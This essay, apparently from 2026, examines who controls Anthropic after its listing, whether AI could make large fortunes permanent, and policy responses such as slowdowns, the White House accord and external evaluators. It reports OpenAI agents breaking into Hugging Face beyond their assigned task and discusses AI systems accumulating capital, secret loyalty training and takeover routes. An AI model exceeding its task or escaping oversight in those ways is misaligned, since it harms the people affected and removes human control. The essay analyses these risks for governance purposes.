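Before the listing, the Trust had the right to choose four of the seven directors, but it had filled only three of those seats by early October. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tied vote under the rules then in force. If the Trust's three directors had disagreed with the other three, who include Amodei and his sister Daniela, he could usually have decided the vote. The Trust could have prevented this by filling its fourth seat.

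NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the Trust cannot directly dismiss Amodei. It would have to elect directors willing to dismiss him, or remove those who refused. On paper this is a serious check, because the founders' 50.1 percent doesn't count in those elections.

Zvi, however, reads Anthropic's prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the Trust if employees side with them. The company's published charter contained no such mechanism before the listing, and loops suspected it was in the Trust's governing agreement, which Anthropic had not made public by early October. If Zvi is right, the Trust can restrain the founders only as long as a large share of employees agrees with it. The events at OpenAI suggest that this would be true in practice whatever the documents allowed.

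The founders also have some influence over who joins the board. Because one body elects most of the directors, Nasdaq classes Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some independence rules. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on the committee that nominates directors.

The balance would shift towards the Trust once most of the founders had gone, because the Class F share would lapse and the Trust's share has no expiry date. The directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, making it harder for outsiders to take over the board.

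### What the 80 percent pledge binds the founders to

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give 80 percent of their stock in the company to philanthropic causes. The Associated Press valued the pledges at $112 billion at the listing price, which matches the value of 80 percent of the 1.69 billion shares the founders held beforehand.

The founders' pledges are not legally binding. Canelakes quotes the prospectus as calling them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided when they will give, how much at a time, or to whom. They also have to hold most of their shares for some months after the listing, and some for up to a year. The embarrassment of breaking such a public promise may be a strong deterrent, but no charity could sue for the money.

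Giving the stock away also wouldn't weaken the founders' control of the company. A founder who gave away 80 percent would keep ten times the holding needed to stay in Founder LLC, along with about $4 billion at the listing price. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, adds that the founders could give through donor-advised funds, accounts from which a donor recommends grants to charities over time. Dario Amodei has already put about 4.6 million shares into such funds, and he still votes those shares although he no longer owns them.

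Anthropic has separately transferred 846.8 million shares to its Public Benefit Fund, which makes this commitment firmer than the founders' pledge. The shares carry no votes and were worth about $70 billion at the listing price. But the fund is a wholly owned subsidiary, and Anthropic has not said when it will start distributing the money.

### Investors and suppliers

Quiroz-Gutierrez values Amazon and Google's combined stakes in Anthropic at about $316 billion, more than twice the founders' $142 billion. The two companies' stakes amount to roughly a fifth of Anthropic, but their Class N shares give them almost no say in its elections. Anthropic's venture investors also have little influence as voters, because there are more than 400 of them and none owns more than 5 percent.

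The two companies have more leverage as suppliers. Anthropic trains and runs its models largely on other companies' computers. Zvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic owes about $450 billion under cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel. That includes $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft, which it must pay whether or not it uses the computers. Anthropic has also agreed to spend up to $86 billion renting Nvidia chips from two smaller companies, Nscale and Lambda.

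Spread evenly, the $450 billion in payments comes to between $45 billion and $64 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or $67 billion a year at that rate. If revenue stayed at that level, the payments would take between two-thirds and nearly all of it. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, so it isn't about to run out of money, but its founders have much less freedom to slow down than one would expect from their voting rights.

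Long contracts also protect Anthropic, because its suppliers have promised to provide the computers, but it is more exposed when a supplier can leave quickly. PitchBook (2026) notes that Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX's xAI division, a direct rival, under an agreement with a 90-day termination clause. Google is also a rival, as well as an investor and a supplier. A rival that supplies Anthropic could hurt it by refusing to sell it more capacity when Anthropic needs it, although the rival would lose a very large customer.

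OpenAI faced the same problem in 2023, when its main investor was also its main supplier of computing power. Google designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres, though it relies on other companies to manufacture the chips. Through their votes, Page and Brin therefore control more of the resources needed for AI than Anthropic's founders do.

### Governments

No share structure protects a company from the state. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* reports that the Trump administration wanted Anthropic to remove guardrails from its models in 2026. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk. The founders' votes could not stop the government from excluding the company as a supplier. But Anthropic still completed a record listing later that year, so a company with many other customers could survive losing the government's favour.

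Governments also set the legal rules for how AI companies are controlled. The attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated conditions with OpenAI before they let its 2025 restructuring go ahead. Delaware law also allows Anthropic to be a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose against shareholders' financial interests.

### Anthropic's founders and Henry Ford

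Anthropic's founders resemble earlier technology founders in some ways. Six of the seven are men, and all had early access to the technology because they had worked at OpenAI. Dario Amodei was in his late thirties when they started Anthropic, about as old as Henry Ford was when he founded his car company.

Anthropic's founders have varied backgrounds. Amodei, Jared Kaplan and McCandlish trained as physicists, but Jack Clark was a journalist and Chris Olah has no university degree. The group is most unusual for how equally it shares money and votes. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts this with SpaceX, whose listing concentrated power in Musk.

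Listing a company usually weakens its founders, but Anthropic's founders still held a majority of the general votes after its listing, and new investors can't dilute that majority. As a group, they are about as safe from other shareholders as Ford was after he bought out the other shareholders in his company. The Economist's judgment, made before the listing, that AI's leaders lacked Ford's control over his company now needs qualifying for Anthropic.

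None of them individually has Ford's power. Amodei needs three colleagues to win a founders' vote, and a board that he doesn't choose could dismiss him. On voting rights alone, Zuckerberg and Musk are much closer to Ford, because each can win a shareholder vote on his own. Ford's company also made much of its own steel and glass by the late 1920s, whereas Anthropic rents its most important equipment from competitors.

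## Whether fortunes made from AI would become permanent

New competitors, taxes and wars eventually cut down many of the fortunes made from earlier technologies. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argue that large fortunes may become permanent once AI can do all the work. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless governments redistribute heavily or a shock such as a war destroys large fortunes. He reasoned that the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns on their savings. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

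### Why workers have gained from accumulation

A bakery with four bakers gains a lot from its first oven and almost nothing from its tenth. If owners keep adding machines while the number of workers stays the same, each new machine earns less, and wages rise because workers are scarce relative to machines. As long as production requires both labour and capital, this limits how much richer the rich can get relative to everyone else.

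Trammell and Patel compare capital owners to people who own all the oases in a desert. One owner who digs another well earns more. If they all keep digging until the desert becomes a swamp, they have far more water to sell, but the price falls so much that they earn less in total.

Machines that need no workers would remove this limit, because they would stay useful no matter how many there were. Capital's share of income would then approach 100 percent, much as in Trammell and Korinek's model of full automation.

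### The elasticity of substitution

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily machines replace workers. It is the percentage by which firms increase capital per worker when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of capital. In an example from *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht 2026), wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20 percent more equipment per worker, so the elasticity is 2.

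The elasticity also determines who gains when owners accumulate capital. Suppose capital per worker rises by 10 percent. With an elasticity of 2, the return on capital falls by only about 5 percent relative to wages, so owners' total income rises relative to workers' income. With an elasticity of 0.5, the return falls by almost 20 percent, and owners lose ground although they own more. At exactly 1, the two effects cancel out. If σ is the elasticity and c is a constant,

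owners' income / workers' income = c · (capital per worker)^((σ−1)/σ)

The exponent is negative when σ is below 1 and positive when σ is above 1. The table shows what the capital share would become if it started at a third and σ stayed constant.

| Elasticity | 10 times as much capital per worker | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1.25 | 44% | 56% | 67% |
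| 2 | 61% | 83% | 94% |

### Evidence that Piketty was wrong about the past

Piketty believed that the elasticity had been above 1 for hundreds of years. Trammell and Patel give several reasons to doubt this. Rich countries have accumulated enormous amounts of capital per worker, but their capital share has stayed between 20 and 40 percent, which would be a strange coincidence if accumulation steadily raised that share. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies also found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States.

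Another reason is that inventors mostly try to save labour. Suppose a firm had 100 workers and 1,000 robots that did the same job equally well. Making the robots 1 percent more efficient would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1 percent more efficient, so inventors would concentrate on the robots. The fact that they mostly try to save labour suggests that labour is the bottleneck. If it were not, capital could already sustain growth by itself, and each improvement in technology would permanently raise the growth rate, but growth in the leading economies has been fairly steady.

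Piketty's main evidence comes from Britain and France, which had less capital relative to output in the mid-twentieth century than before or since. With an elasticity below 1, scarce capital should have earned a larger share of income, but its share dipped. Trammell and Patel point out that both countries regulated capital unusually heavily at the time. They also cite the economist Matthew Rognlie, who left out housing, allowed for depreciation, and found that the capital stock and the capital share had moved in opposite directions.

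The case against Piketty's account of history is strong. But if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor has never been well above 1 for a whole economy, the forecast about large fortunes has no historical precedent.

### The end of turnover among the rich

Even if nearly all income went to owners of capital, that alone would not make anyone's fortune permanent, because capital can change hands. Much of the turnover among the rich today comes from small private companies that grow very fast, largely by taking customers from established firms. The founders and early employees of these small companies keep part of the gain, so some of the largest new fortunes go to people who were not already rich.

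Trammell and Patel expect this turnover to end when capital itself can do the work of entrepreneurs. If an AI system can think of a business and run it, whoever owns the system gets the founder's share and can leave the system to their children. Investors could buy AI systems to do anything a talented person with no money could offer to do for them.

Large investors would also keep their access to deals that small savers cannot join. Private firms held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent now. Trammell and Patel attribute the increase partly to the growing importance of secret technology, whose value only a large investor can afford to check. AI might make such checks cheap or help small savers pool their money, but Trammell and Patel doubt that the rich would lose their advantage entirely.

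Ownership would be very unequal from the start. The richest 1 percent of Americans own 54 percent of household-held public stock, and the poorest half own 1 percent. People in the poorest half have about 50 percent of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, and ordinary houses can't be used to build robots or run AI.

### Two fortunes with different saving rates

Small differences in behaviour would also have large effects. Suppose a saver and a spender each own $1 billion and earn 10 percent a year. The saver reinvests 90 percent of his returns and the spender reinvests half, so their fortunes grow by 9 and 5 percent a year. After 50 years, the saver has $74 billion and the spender has $11 billion:

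(1.09 / 1.05)⁵⁰ ≈ 6.5

If both keep the same habits but earn 30 percent, their fortunes grow by 27 and 15 percent a year, and after 50 years the saver is about 143 times as rich as the spender. The higher return makes the gap grow faster. In today's economy, a great deal of saving would push down returns and slow this growth. With full automation, returns might not fall, and the spender could not catch up by working.

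Investors also have to take the right amount of risk. If someone could bet any part of their fortune once a year at even odds, with a 60 percent chance of winning, betting a fifth each time would make the fortune grow by about 2 percent a year in the long run. Betting half would make it shrink by about 3 percent a year, even though each bet is favorable, because a win followed by a loss turns $100 into $75. The Kelly rule, a formula for investing, gives a fifth as the best bet for long-run growth. Trammell and Patel argue that among people who save equally and have the same opportunities, those who roughly follow this rule would almost certainly end up with nearly everything.

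This result is about whoever saves and invests in this way for a very long time, which might not include today's AI founders. A founder who spent freely, or kept everything in one company that failed, would lose out to a more careful investor who had never worked in AI.

### Laine on ambition and Alexander's reply

Rudolf Laine worries less about income than about the loss of ambition. In *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, he argues that talent is surprisingly hard to buy today. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion in 2000, when he founded the rocket company Blue Origin, but SpaceX started two years later with much less money and has achieved far more. Talented people are rare and hard for outsiders to recognise, and many care about things other than pay.

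AI would remove these difficulties. An investor could run as many copies of the best AI engineer as he could afford, and none would refuse to work on a dull project. He could fund hundreds of companies with AI in every job instead of searching for a promising founder. Laine concludes that people who started without money could no longer overtake people who had it. The best outcome he expects by default resembles a richer, more unequal and completely static Norway, where everyone lives well but the important families are the ones that were important before AI took over.

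Scott Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten with eight reasons for doubt. He thinks it fairly likely that governments would tax large fortunes enough to shrink them relative to the economy. Voters tolerate rich entrepreneurs today partly because the economy needs them, and they may be less patient with "immortal unemployed plutocrats". Several of his other reasons depend on space colonies or virtual worlds, which he admits are science fiction.

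He also suggests that the widest gap might be between generations. If everyone received a basic income of $50,000 and investments grew a thousandfold in a year, someone who saved half would have $25 million a year later, while a friend who spent it all would have only the next payment. People born centuries later could never catch up with those who started saving at the beginning. A basic income would therefore prevent poverty but not permanent inequality, and it might create a new kind of inequality.

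In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Alexander calls rule by a few rich owners a "tiny shoreline" between human extinction and abundance for everyone, but he gives no figures. Forethought's newsletter gives a rough estimate of 23 percent for control by fewer than 25 people, which suggests that this kind of outcome is much more likely than Alexander implies.

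### Whether returns would stay high

Albrecht, an economist, objects that Trammell and Patel go too quickly from a rising capital share to a share of 100 percent. Reaching 100 percent requires either that machines replace people perfectly at every task or that capital keeps accumulating forever. Owners will keep adding capital only while the next machine earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward them for waiting. He suggests a reward of 3 to 5 percent a year. AI hardware could lose 30 percent of its value a year, mainly because newer hardware makes it obsolete.

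On those figures, capital would keep accumulating only if the return before depreciation exceeded 33 percent at every level of capital. If the return fell below that, accumulation would stop, perhaps with the capital share at 70 or 80 percent.

Albrecht's hurdle may be too high. Old hardware loses value because new hardware does more for the same money, so the same progress also raises what a dollar of new investment can produce. Even a capital share of 80 percent would cut workers' share from two-thirds of income to a fifth. But he is right that the endpoint doesn't follow from easy substitution alone, and people could still save from their wages until the economy reached it.

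Even if owners as a group earned high returns, AI companies might not. Trammell and Patel accept that, if history is any guide, most of the profits from AI will go to people who own whatever AI makes more valuable. Founders whose wealth is nearly all in one AI company would have to sell much of their stock and buy other assets before competitors caught up. Those who did so in time could stay rich, but they would own less of the company they had founded.

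### Human work that customers still want

Workers could keep a large share of income if customers wanted humans to do some jobs. In a debate with Trammell on Patel's podcast, Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, described an experiment in which people offered real money for an art print. They offered much more for a unique print if it was made by a person rather than by AI. When they heard that there were 500 copies, the human print lost much of its extra value, while the AI print's value stayed the same. Imas thinks buyers were paying for a connection with the artist.

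He expects this preference to matter in ordinary jobs too. A doctor's AI might do the paperwork and make the diagnosis, but a patient might pay extra to have a person explain it. If so, human work would become more expensive as everything else became cheaper, and a larger share of people's spending would go to workers.

Trammell answers by imagining a Mongolian economist centuries ago who tries to predict what people will buy once machines do most of the work. Knowing only horses, yurts and yogurt, the economist might expect people soon to have enough of all three and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented thousands of other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of total spending. Trammell expects new machine-made goods to keep the share spent on work like singing small, although he says it could go either way.

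Patel adds that money would leak out of an economy of people serving one another, because a barista spends some of her wages on machine-made goods and the robot factories that make them don't buy coffee. The factories' owners might, though, so the size of the leak depends on what rich people want to buy.

The world has trillions of times as many transistors as it once did, but the share of spending that goes to computing has fallen because the price fell faster than the quantity rose. If AI followed the same pattern, its owners could have vast numbers of machines and a shrinking share of income. But Patel notes that renting an Nvidia H100, a chip for running AI, costs more now than three years ago because better models make each chip more useful. Imas says economists lack data on what people would pay for human service, so confident forecasts in either direction are premature.

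Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, also expects people to keep preferring things made by humans, according to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*. Thompson makes his living from human-made content, and he acknowledges in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* that his optimism about it might be wishful thinking.

### Landowners in the Industrial Revolution

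Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, doubts that owning capital would keep any human in control. He cites European aristocrats, who in 1800 dominated politics and owned most of the land, then the main form of capital. They were well placed to make the huge investments that industry needed, but within a century or two they had become a minor force, in many countries without a revolution.

Millidge's explanation is that the most profitable capital took new forms. Factories and railways earned far more than farmland, but an estate owner had little idea which would succeed. Investing across the whole economy would have helped, but the best new businesses often grew from a small loan by reinvesting their own profits, so outsiders could not buy a share.

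Small losses of new wealth to newcomers add up over time. In Millidge's simplified calculation, if existing owners lose 1 percent of new wealth to newcomers in each economic generation, they keep half of their original share after about 69 generations. If they lose half each time, they keep 0.1 percent of that share after ten generations. Faster growth shortens these generations. Millidge fears that the newcomers will be AI systems that trade on their own account, know far more about the new industries than human investors do, and accumulate their own capital.

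The parallel with aristocrats is weaker for fortunes made from AI. Aristocrats correspond to people who were rich before AI, while AI founders resemble the industrialists who overtook them. If AI is the last major transition, no later form of capital would displace the founders. But industries could keep changing within an AI economy, and owners would have to keep finding good new investments.

AI systems could take over ownership only if the law allowed them to own things or was not enforced. Millidge thinks companies have little direct reason to build AI that works for itself. But he argues that owners may lose control while their shares remain valid, because managers already know far more about a company than its shareholders do. If AI managers understood the business and the human shareholders did not, the shareholders might keep collecting dividends without deciding anything important.

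### Property that its owners cannot defend

Shares are worth something only while courts and police enforce the owners' rights. Fernando Borretti's *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* describes an automated society with AI doing the work at the bottom, the state at the top, and a thin layer of shareholders between them. The shareholders run nothing and command no army. In a war, a state that wanted their factories could change the owners' names in a database, and the same AI systems would keep doing the same work.

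States that respect property usually do better than states that seize it. Borretti thinks this is because people stop working and investing when they expect the state to take the results. Obedient AI would continue regardless, so a state could seize property without the usual economic damage, and the rich would lose one of their best protections.

His argument is weakest where he treats shareholders and the state as separate. He says the rich have less political power than people think, but rich people can fund campaigns, buy newspapers and take jobs in government. A president who depended on an AI company's owners would have reasons to leave their property alone. If the state seized everything, private fortunes would end, but power could become even more concentrated, as it was in Soviet industry.

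Borretti, like Kulveit and colleagues, expects competition to push officials aside too, since states that let AI make military decisions would react faster than those that waited for human commanders. *Against the permanent underclass* allows for a period of high returns to capital and an unhappy underclass, but raises the question of how capital owners could make their position permanent without a state to protect them.

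Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive full automation, because people may still be able to cause enough destruction to demand a say even if nobody needs their work. A commenter on their essay who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* replied that biological weapons threaten people much more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. Such a state would also have a strong reason to watch or disarm a population that could use them.

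Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, accepts that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's assumptions but finds the assumptions themselves far less plausible, especially that humans would still own most capital and that everyone would respect their claims to entire galaxies. His objections and Borretti's argument suggest that permanent inequality of some kind is more likely than permanent private fortunes, since control could pass to a government or to AI.

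### Heirs and charities

Families have often broken up their own fortunes by dividing them among their children. Alexander points out that if a tycoon has four children and each of them has four, every grandchild inherits a sixteenth of the fortune. Whether this offsets accumulation depends on the rate of return. Suppose that after 30 years the saver from the earlier example leaves his money to four children, and the spender leaves hers to one. Each of the saver's children gets about three-quarters as much as the spender's child if both parents earned 10 percent a year, but about five times as much if both earned 30 percent.

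Some rich people would have one heir or none, and medicine might let them live so long that they seldom needed heirs. Trammell and Patel also expect families to use trusts more often to stop descendants from spending their inheritance. Families would have a strong motive to do this, because an heir who squandered a fortune could never earn another.

Large gifts, such as those Anthropic's founders have promised, would reduce the donors' share of wealth but might not spread the money widely. American foundations generally have to spend 5 percent of their assets a year. If investments returned 30 percent, a foundation that spent only the minimum would grow by about 25 percent a year. The money would serve a charitable purpose, but a few trustees could control it indefinitely.

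### Relative inequality and absolute poverty

In the example with a 30 percent return, the spender falls far behind the saver but still turns $1 billion into more than $1 trillion in 50 years. People can become much richer while their share of the world's wealth shrinks almost to nothing. Beren Millidge expects something like this for humanity as a whole, with people living better than ever on a tiny share of an economy that AI controls.

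Zvi sees nothing wrong with such inequality by itself. He would gladly accept freedom from ageing and a thousand times his present wealth while someone else owned galaxies. Patel thinks it would be hard to justify the heirs of Google co-founder Larry Page owning galaxies, even if everyone else had an income of $10 million a year.

The economist Tom Holden, whose reply Zvi discusses, argues that inequality in what people consume matters more than inequality in what they own. The two can differ greatly. With a 10 percent return, the saver spends $10 million in the first year and the spender spends $50 million. The spender continues to spend more for about 43 years. After 50 years, the saver is 6.5 times as rich as the spender but spends only 1.3 times as much. Consumption is a good measure of how well they live, but it leaves out the influence over companies and politicians that the saver's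 $74 billion could buy.

Poverty would be a danger for people who had no capital, since they would earn nothing even if returns were very high. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If their wages fell below what they needed to live on, they would depend on redistribution or charity. The cost of supporting them might become small relative to total wealth, but that could take decades. Laine calculates that if American billionaires gave 1 percent of their wealth to people abroad, that wealth would have to double about 16 times before the gift came to $500,000 for every person on Earth. At 30 percent growth a year, this would take about 42 years, which is much too long for someone who has just lost their only income.

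Poor countries, too, could grow richer without catching up with rich ones. On average, they have grown faster than rich countries for about 75 years, because they could import machines and methods that made their workers more productive. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to slow or end this, leaving each country's income roughly in proportion to the capital it started with. If every economy grew by 20 percent a year, a country with a hundredth of America's income per person would reach America's present level in about 25 years, but America's income per person would still be a hundred times higher. The country's poorer citizens would benefit only if they owned some of the capital or the government gave them part of the proceeds.

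## What follows for the governance of AI

A later government could help people who fell behind because of AI, but only if it still had the power to do so. If AI is the last major transition and its winners keep control, later governments may never have that power. People who take this possibility seriously usually conclude that societies should act before advanced AI arrives, even if permanent control by a few people is fairly unlikely.

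### Acting now or waiting

Suppose a safeguard costs c, and there is a probability p that society will suffer a loss L without it. A government that acts now pays c whether or not the danger is real. A government that waits finds out first and pays only if it has to, but by then the safeguard may work less well. If early action prevents a fraction s of the loss and late action prevents only a fraction r, acting now is better when

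p · (s − r) · L > (1 − p) · c

The left side is the average extra damage from waiting, and the right side is the average saving. The table shows how large the loss must be, as a multiple of the cost, for early action to be worthwhile.

| Probability that the danger is real | s − r = 1 | s − r = 0.5 | s − r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 99 times | 198 times | 990 times |
| 10 percent | 9 times | 18 times | 90 times |
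| 50 percent | 1 time | 2 times | 10 times |

Finality matters because it lowers r. If no later transition will unseat the winners, late action achieves little, and even a modest probability is enough to justify a fairly expensive safeguard. If voters, courts or rivals could still redistribute power afterwards, s and r are close and the case for early action is weaker. If s and r are equal, waiting is better, however large the loss.

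But r can be low even if AI is not the last transition. A dictatorship that lasted a century before some new technology brought it down would outlast nearly everyone alive when it began. The argument for acting early therefore requires that the loss be very hard to reverse, which is a weaker condition than AI being the last transition.

Waiting also leaves less time to make decisions. Forethought compares a tenfold acceleration of technology to technology advancing at its usual pace while people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban missile crisis negotiations, thought the government would have chosen a different and much riskier course if it had had only 24 hours to decide.

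One objection is that this reasoning can justify almost anything. In *Following Trump Executive Order on AI, Congress Must Act*, Frazier (2025) wants Congress to stop American states from enforcing laws that treat the smallest possibility of disaster as a reason for extreme precaution. If the probability of disaster were one in a million, a safeguard costing $1 billion would be worthwhile only if it prevented a loss of about $1,000 trillion, or ten years of world output. Someone who counts every future generation could easily reach that figure, so weak evidence for the probability p should not be accepted just because the loss L is huge. The estimates in Forethought's newsletter, though very uncertain, imply a probability of several percent.

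Frazier's alternative is to let companies experiment and learn from errors that are "small and diverse". That is good advice for most technologies, but it doesn't help with a single large error that nobody can undo.

### Slowing development

One response to the claim that change will accelerate is to slow AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on safety can keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, his two reasons were that AI has begun to help build its successors and that OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task, breaking into another AI company, Hugging Face, in the summer of 2026. He thinks "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the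 risk.

Amodei doesn't propose to stop training models. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access, much like that of its own employees, so that they can check how it trains and deploys its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

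The later steps are necessary because the leading companies are only months apart. If one slowed down alone and lost a year, its rivals would overtake it and determine how fast AI develops. Anthropic would also still owe tens of billions of dollars a year under its long-term contracts for computing power. If all the American companies slowed down together, the same problem would arise with China.

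Antitrust law makes the second step difficult because it generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei acknowledges that some coordination would need government support. House Speaker Mike Johnson has instead told the companies to slow down on their own if they want to. He opposes a moratorium because America would "lose our edge to China", according to WVIA's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). His advice assumes that each company can slow down alone without losing too much to its competitors.

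The third step is even harder. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips out of China and stop Chinese companies from copying American models. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development. If China's leaders believed AI was the last transition, they would see such a slowdown as accepting second place forever.

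Delaying advanced AI could also mean more deaths from disease. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to about 6 million more. Counting only people alive now, a year's delay would still save more lives on average than it lost if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by more than about 0.07 percentage points. The comparison is harder for a catastrophe in which people survive under somebody's permanent control.

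A law could impose the slowdown that companies find hard to arrange. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. Boston 25 News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reports penalties of up to 20 years in prison.

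The pause would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Regulators could check this limit fairly easily, because training at that scale takes a large data centre. But the computing power needed for a given level of performance has been falling by about two-thirds a year. After three years at that rate, a developer could stay under the limit and match a system that once needed 27 times as much computing power. A fixed threshold therefore restrains hardware growth but does much less to slow the software loop, the loop that could accelerate most suddenly.

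The definition of superintelligence is another difficulty. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's overview, lists among the bill's criteria the ability to speed up AI research and to break into secured systems. AI systems have already done both, so the ban's scope depends on how many criteria a system has to meet.

A temporary slowdown makes sense even if other transitions will follow AI, because companies need time to repair security flaws. A permanent ban gives up far more, so it is hard to defend unless the harm would be irreversible or no one will ever learn to control such systems.

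### The White House accord

President Trump rejected Amodei's call within days. He described the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world as a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). On 29 September he and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits the companies to four layers of checks:

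- internal controls on what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack other systems;
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the auditors' reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it does not appoint a common auditor or set a single method of testing. The signatories left open the possibility of legislation, writing that "it may make sense to codify these steps", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

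On 3 December, the companies agreed with US officials to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January as well. A federal task force that Trump announced in October is also due to report on AI's risks and opportunities by early February.

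These deadlines make the accord easier to judge because outsiders can see whether a company has hired an auditor, though they can't easily find out what the auditor finds. Publicly traded companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but the law requires those audits and punishes false ones. The accord has no comparable penalty, and a company close to a decisive lead would have the strongest reason to break its promise.

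The accord sets no limit on the pace of development and barely addresses who controls AI. Its auditors are to check whether AI behaves as intended, but if a chief executive planning to seize power intended his models to obey him, obedient models could pass. The checks are cheap and useful against accidents, whether or not AI is the last major transition, but they offer much less protection against the people who run the companies.

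### Limits on any one actor's control

To prevent a seizure of power, others must be able to stop any person, company or government that uses the most capable AI. Forethought recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties within and between those countries. Governments could do this through permits, subsidies and export rules. These are easier to enforce than most software rules because chip factories and large data centres are hard to hide.

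Dispersal costs money, gives thieves more targets, and gives more people dangerous abilities. If the best models could help someone make a biological weapon, a government would have good reason to limit access to them, even though that would leave more power with the few who still had access. Access could differ by purpose, so a government might let rival companies and other democracies use a model for defence while denying the public its most dangerous abilities.

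Outside evaluators could also help guard against the coup that Davidson and colleagues described, which depends on someone secretly training loyalty into one generation of AI and passing it to the next. Tests of a finished model might miss this, so evaluators would have a better chance of noticing it if they watched the training process. They would also need to report to someone other than the chief executive.

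Amodei's embedded evaluators would have suitable access, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to admitting them. Embedding evaluators may be the most cost-effective of the policies, because they cost little compared with training a model and could catch accidents as well as plots. They would be worthwhile even if the probability of disaster were low or AI turned out to be an ordinary technology.

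Armed forces need separate safeguards. An army could buy robots from several suppliers, require two or more people to approve important orders, and train its systems to refuse plainly illegal ones. These safeguards would make the robots slower and more expensive, so generals who feared a foreign rival might resist them. A country could accept these drawbacks more easily if its rivals adopted similar rules.

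The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the summer of 2026, would have a Commerce Department official license independent organisations to assess AI companies. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development or use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A separate proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to be able to shut down their systems and would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.

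Such powers could stop a company from overpowering the state, but the president can dismiss both secretaries at will. A president allied with one AI company could have only its rivals suspended, which would help along one of the routes that Forethought's newsletter considers most likely. The president already has influence over companies that he has no legal power to run. In November 2026 Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive 11 days after he resigned. Trump and the vice president had pressed the directors to do so, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

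A law could reduce this danger by dividing the authority. For example, an emergency order might lapse after two weeks unless a court confirmed it, and officials might have to apply the same test to every company with a comparable model. This would slow officials down somewhat, but a short order could still take effect at once while the court considered whether to extend it.

Forethought also wants countries to agree on rules for claiming resources in space before anyone can exploit them on a large scale. Only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output reaches the Earth. A country or company that captured most of the rest could dominate everyone else without attacking them. If an agreement already made such a claim illegal, other countries would be more likely to intervene while they still could. Countries would give up almost nothing by agreeing now, though the agreement's value depends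 on whether some very ambitious forecasts are right.

### Taxing capital

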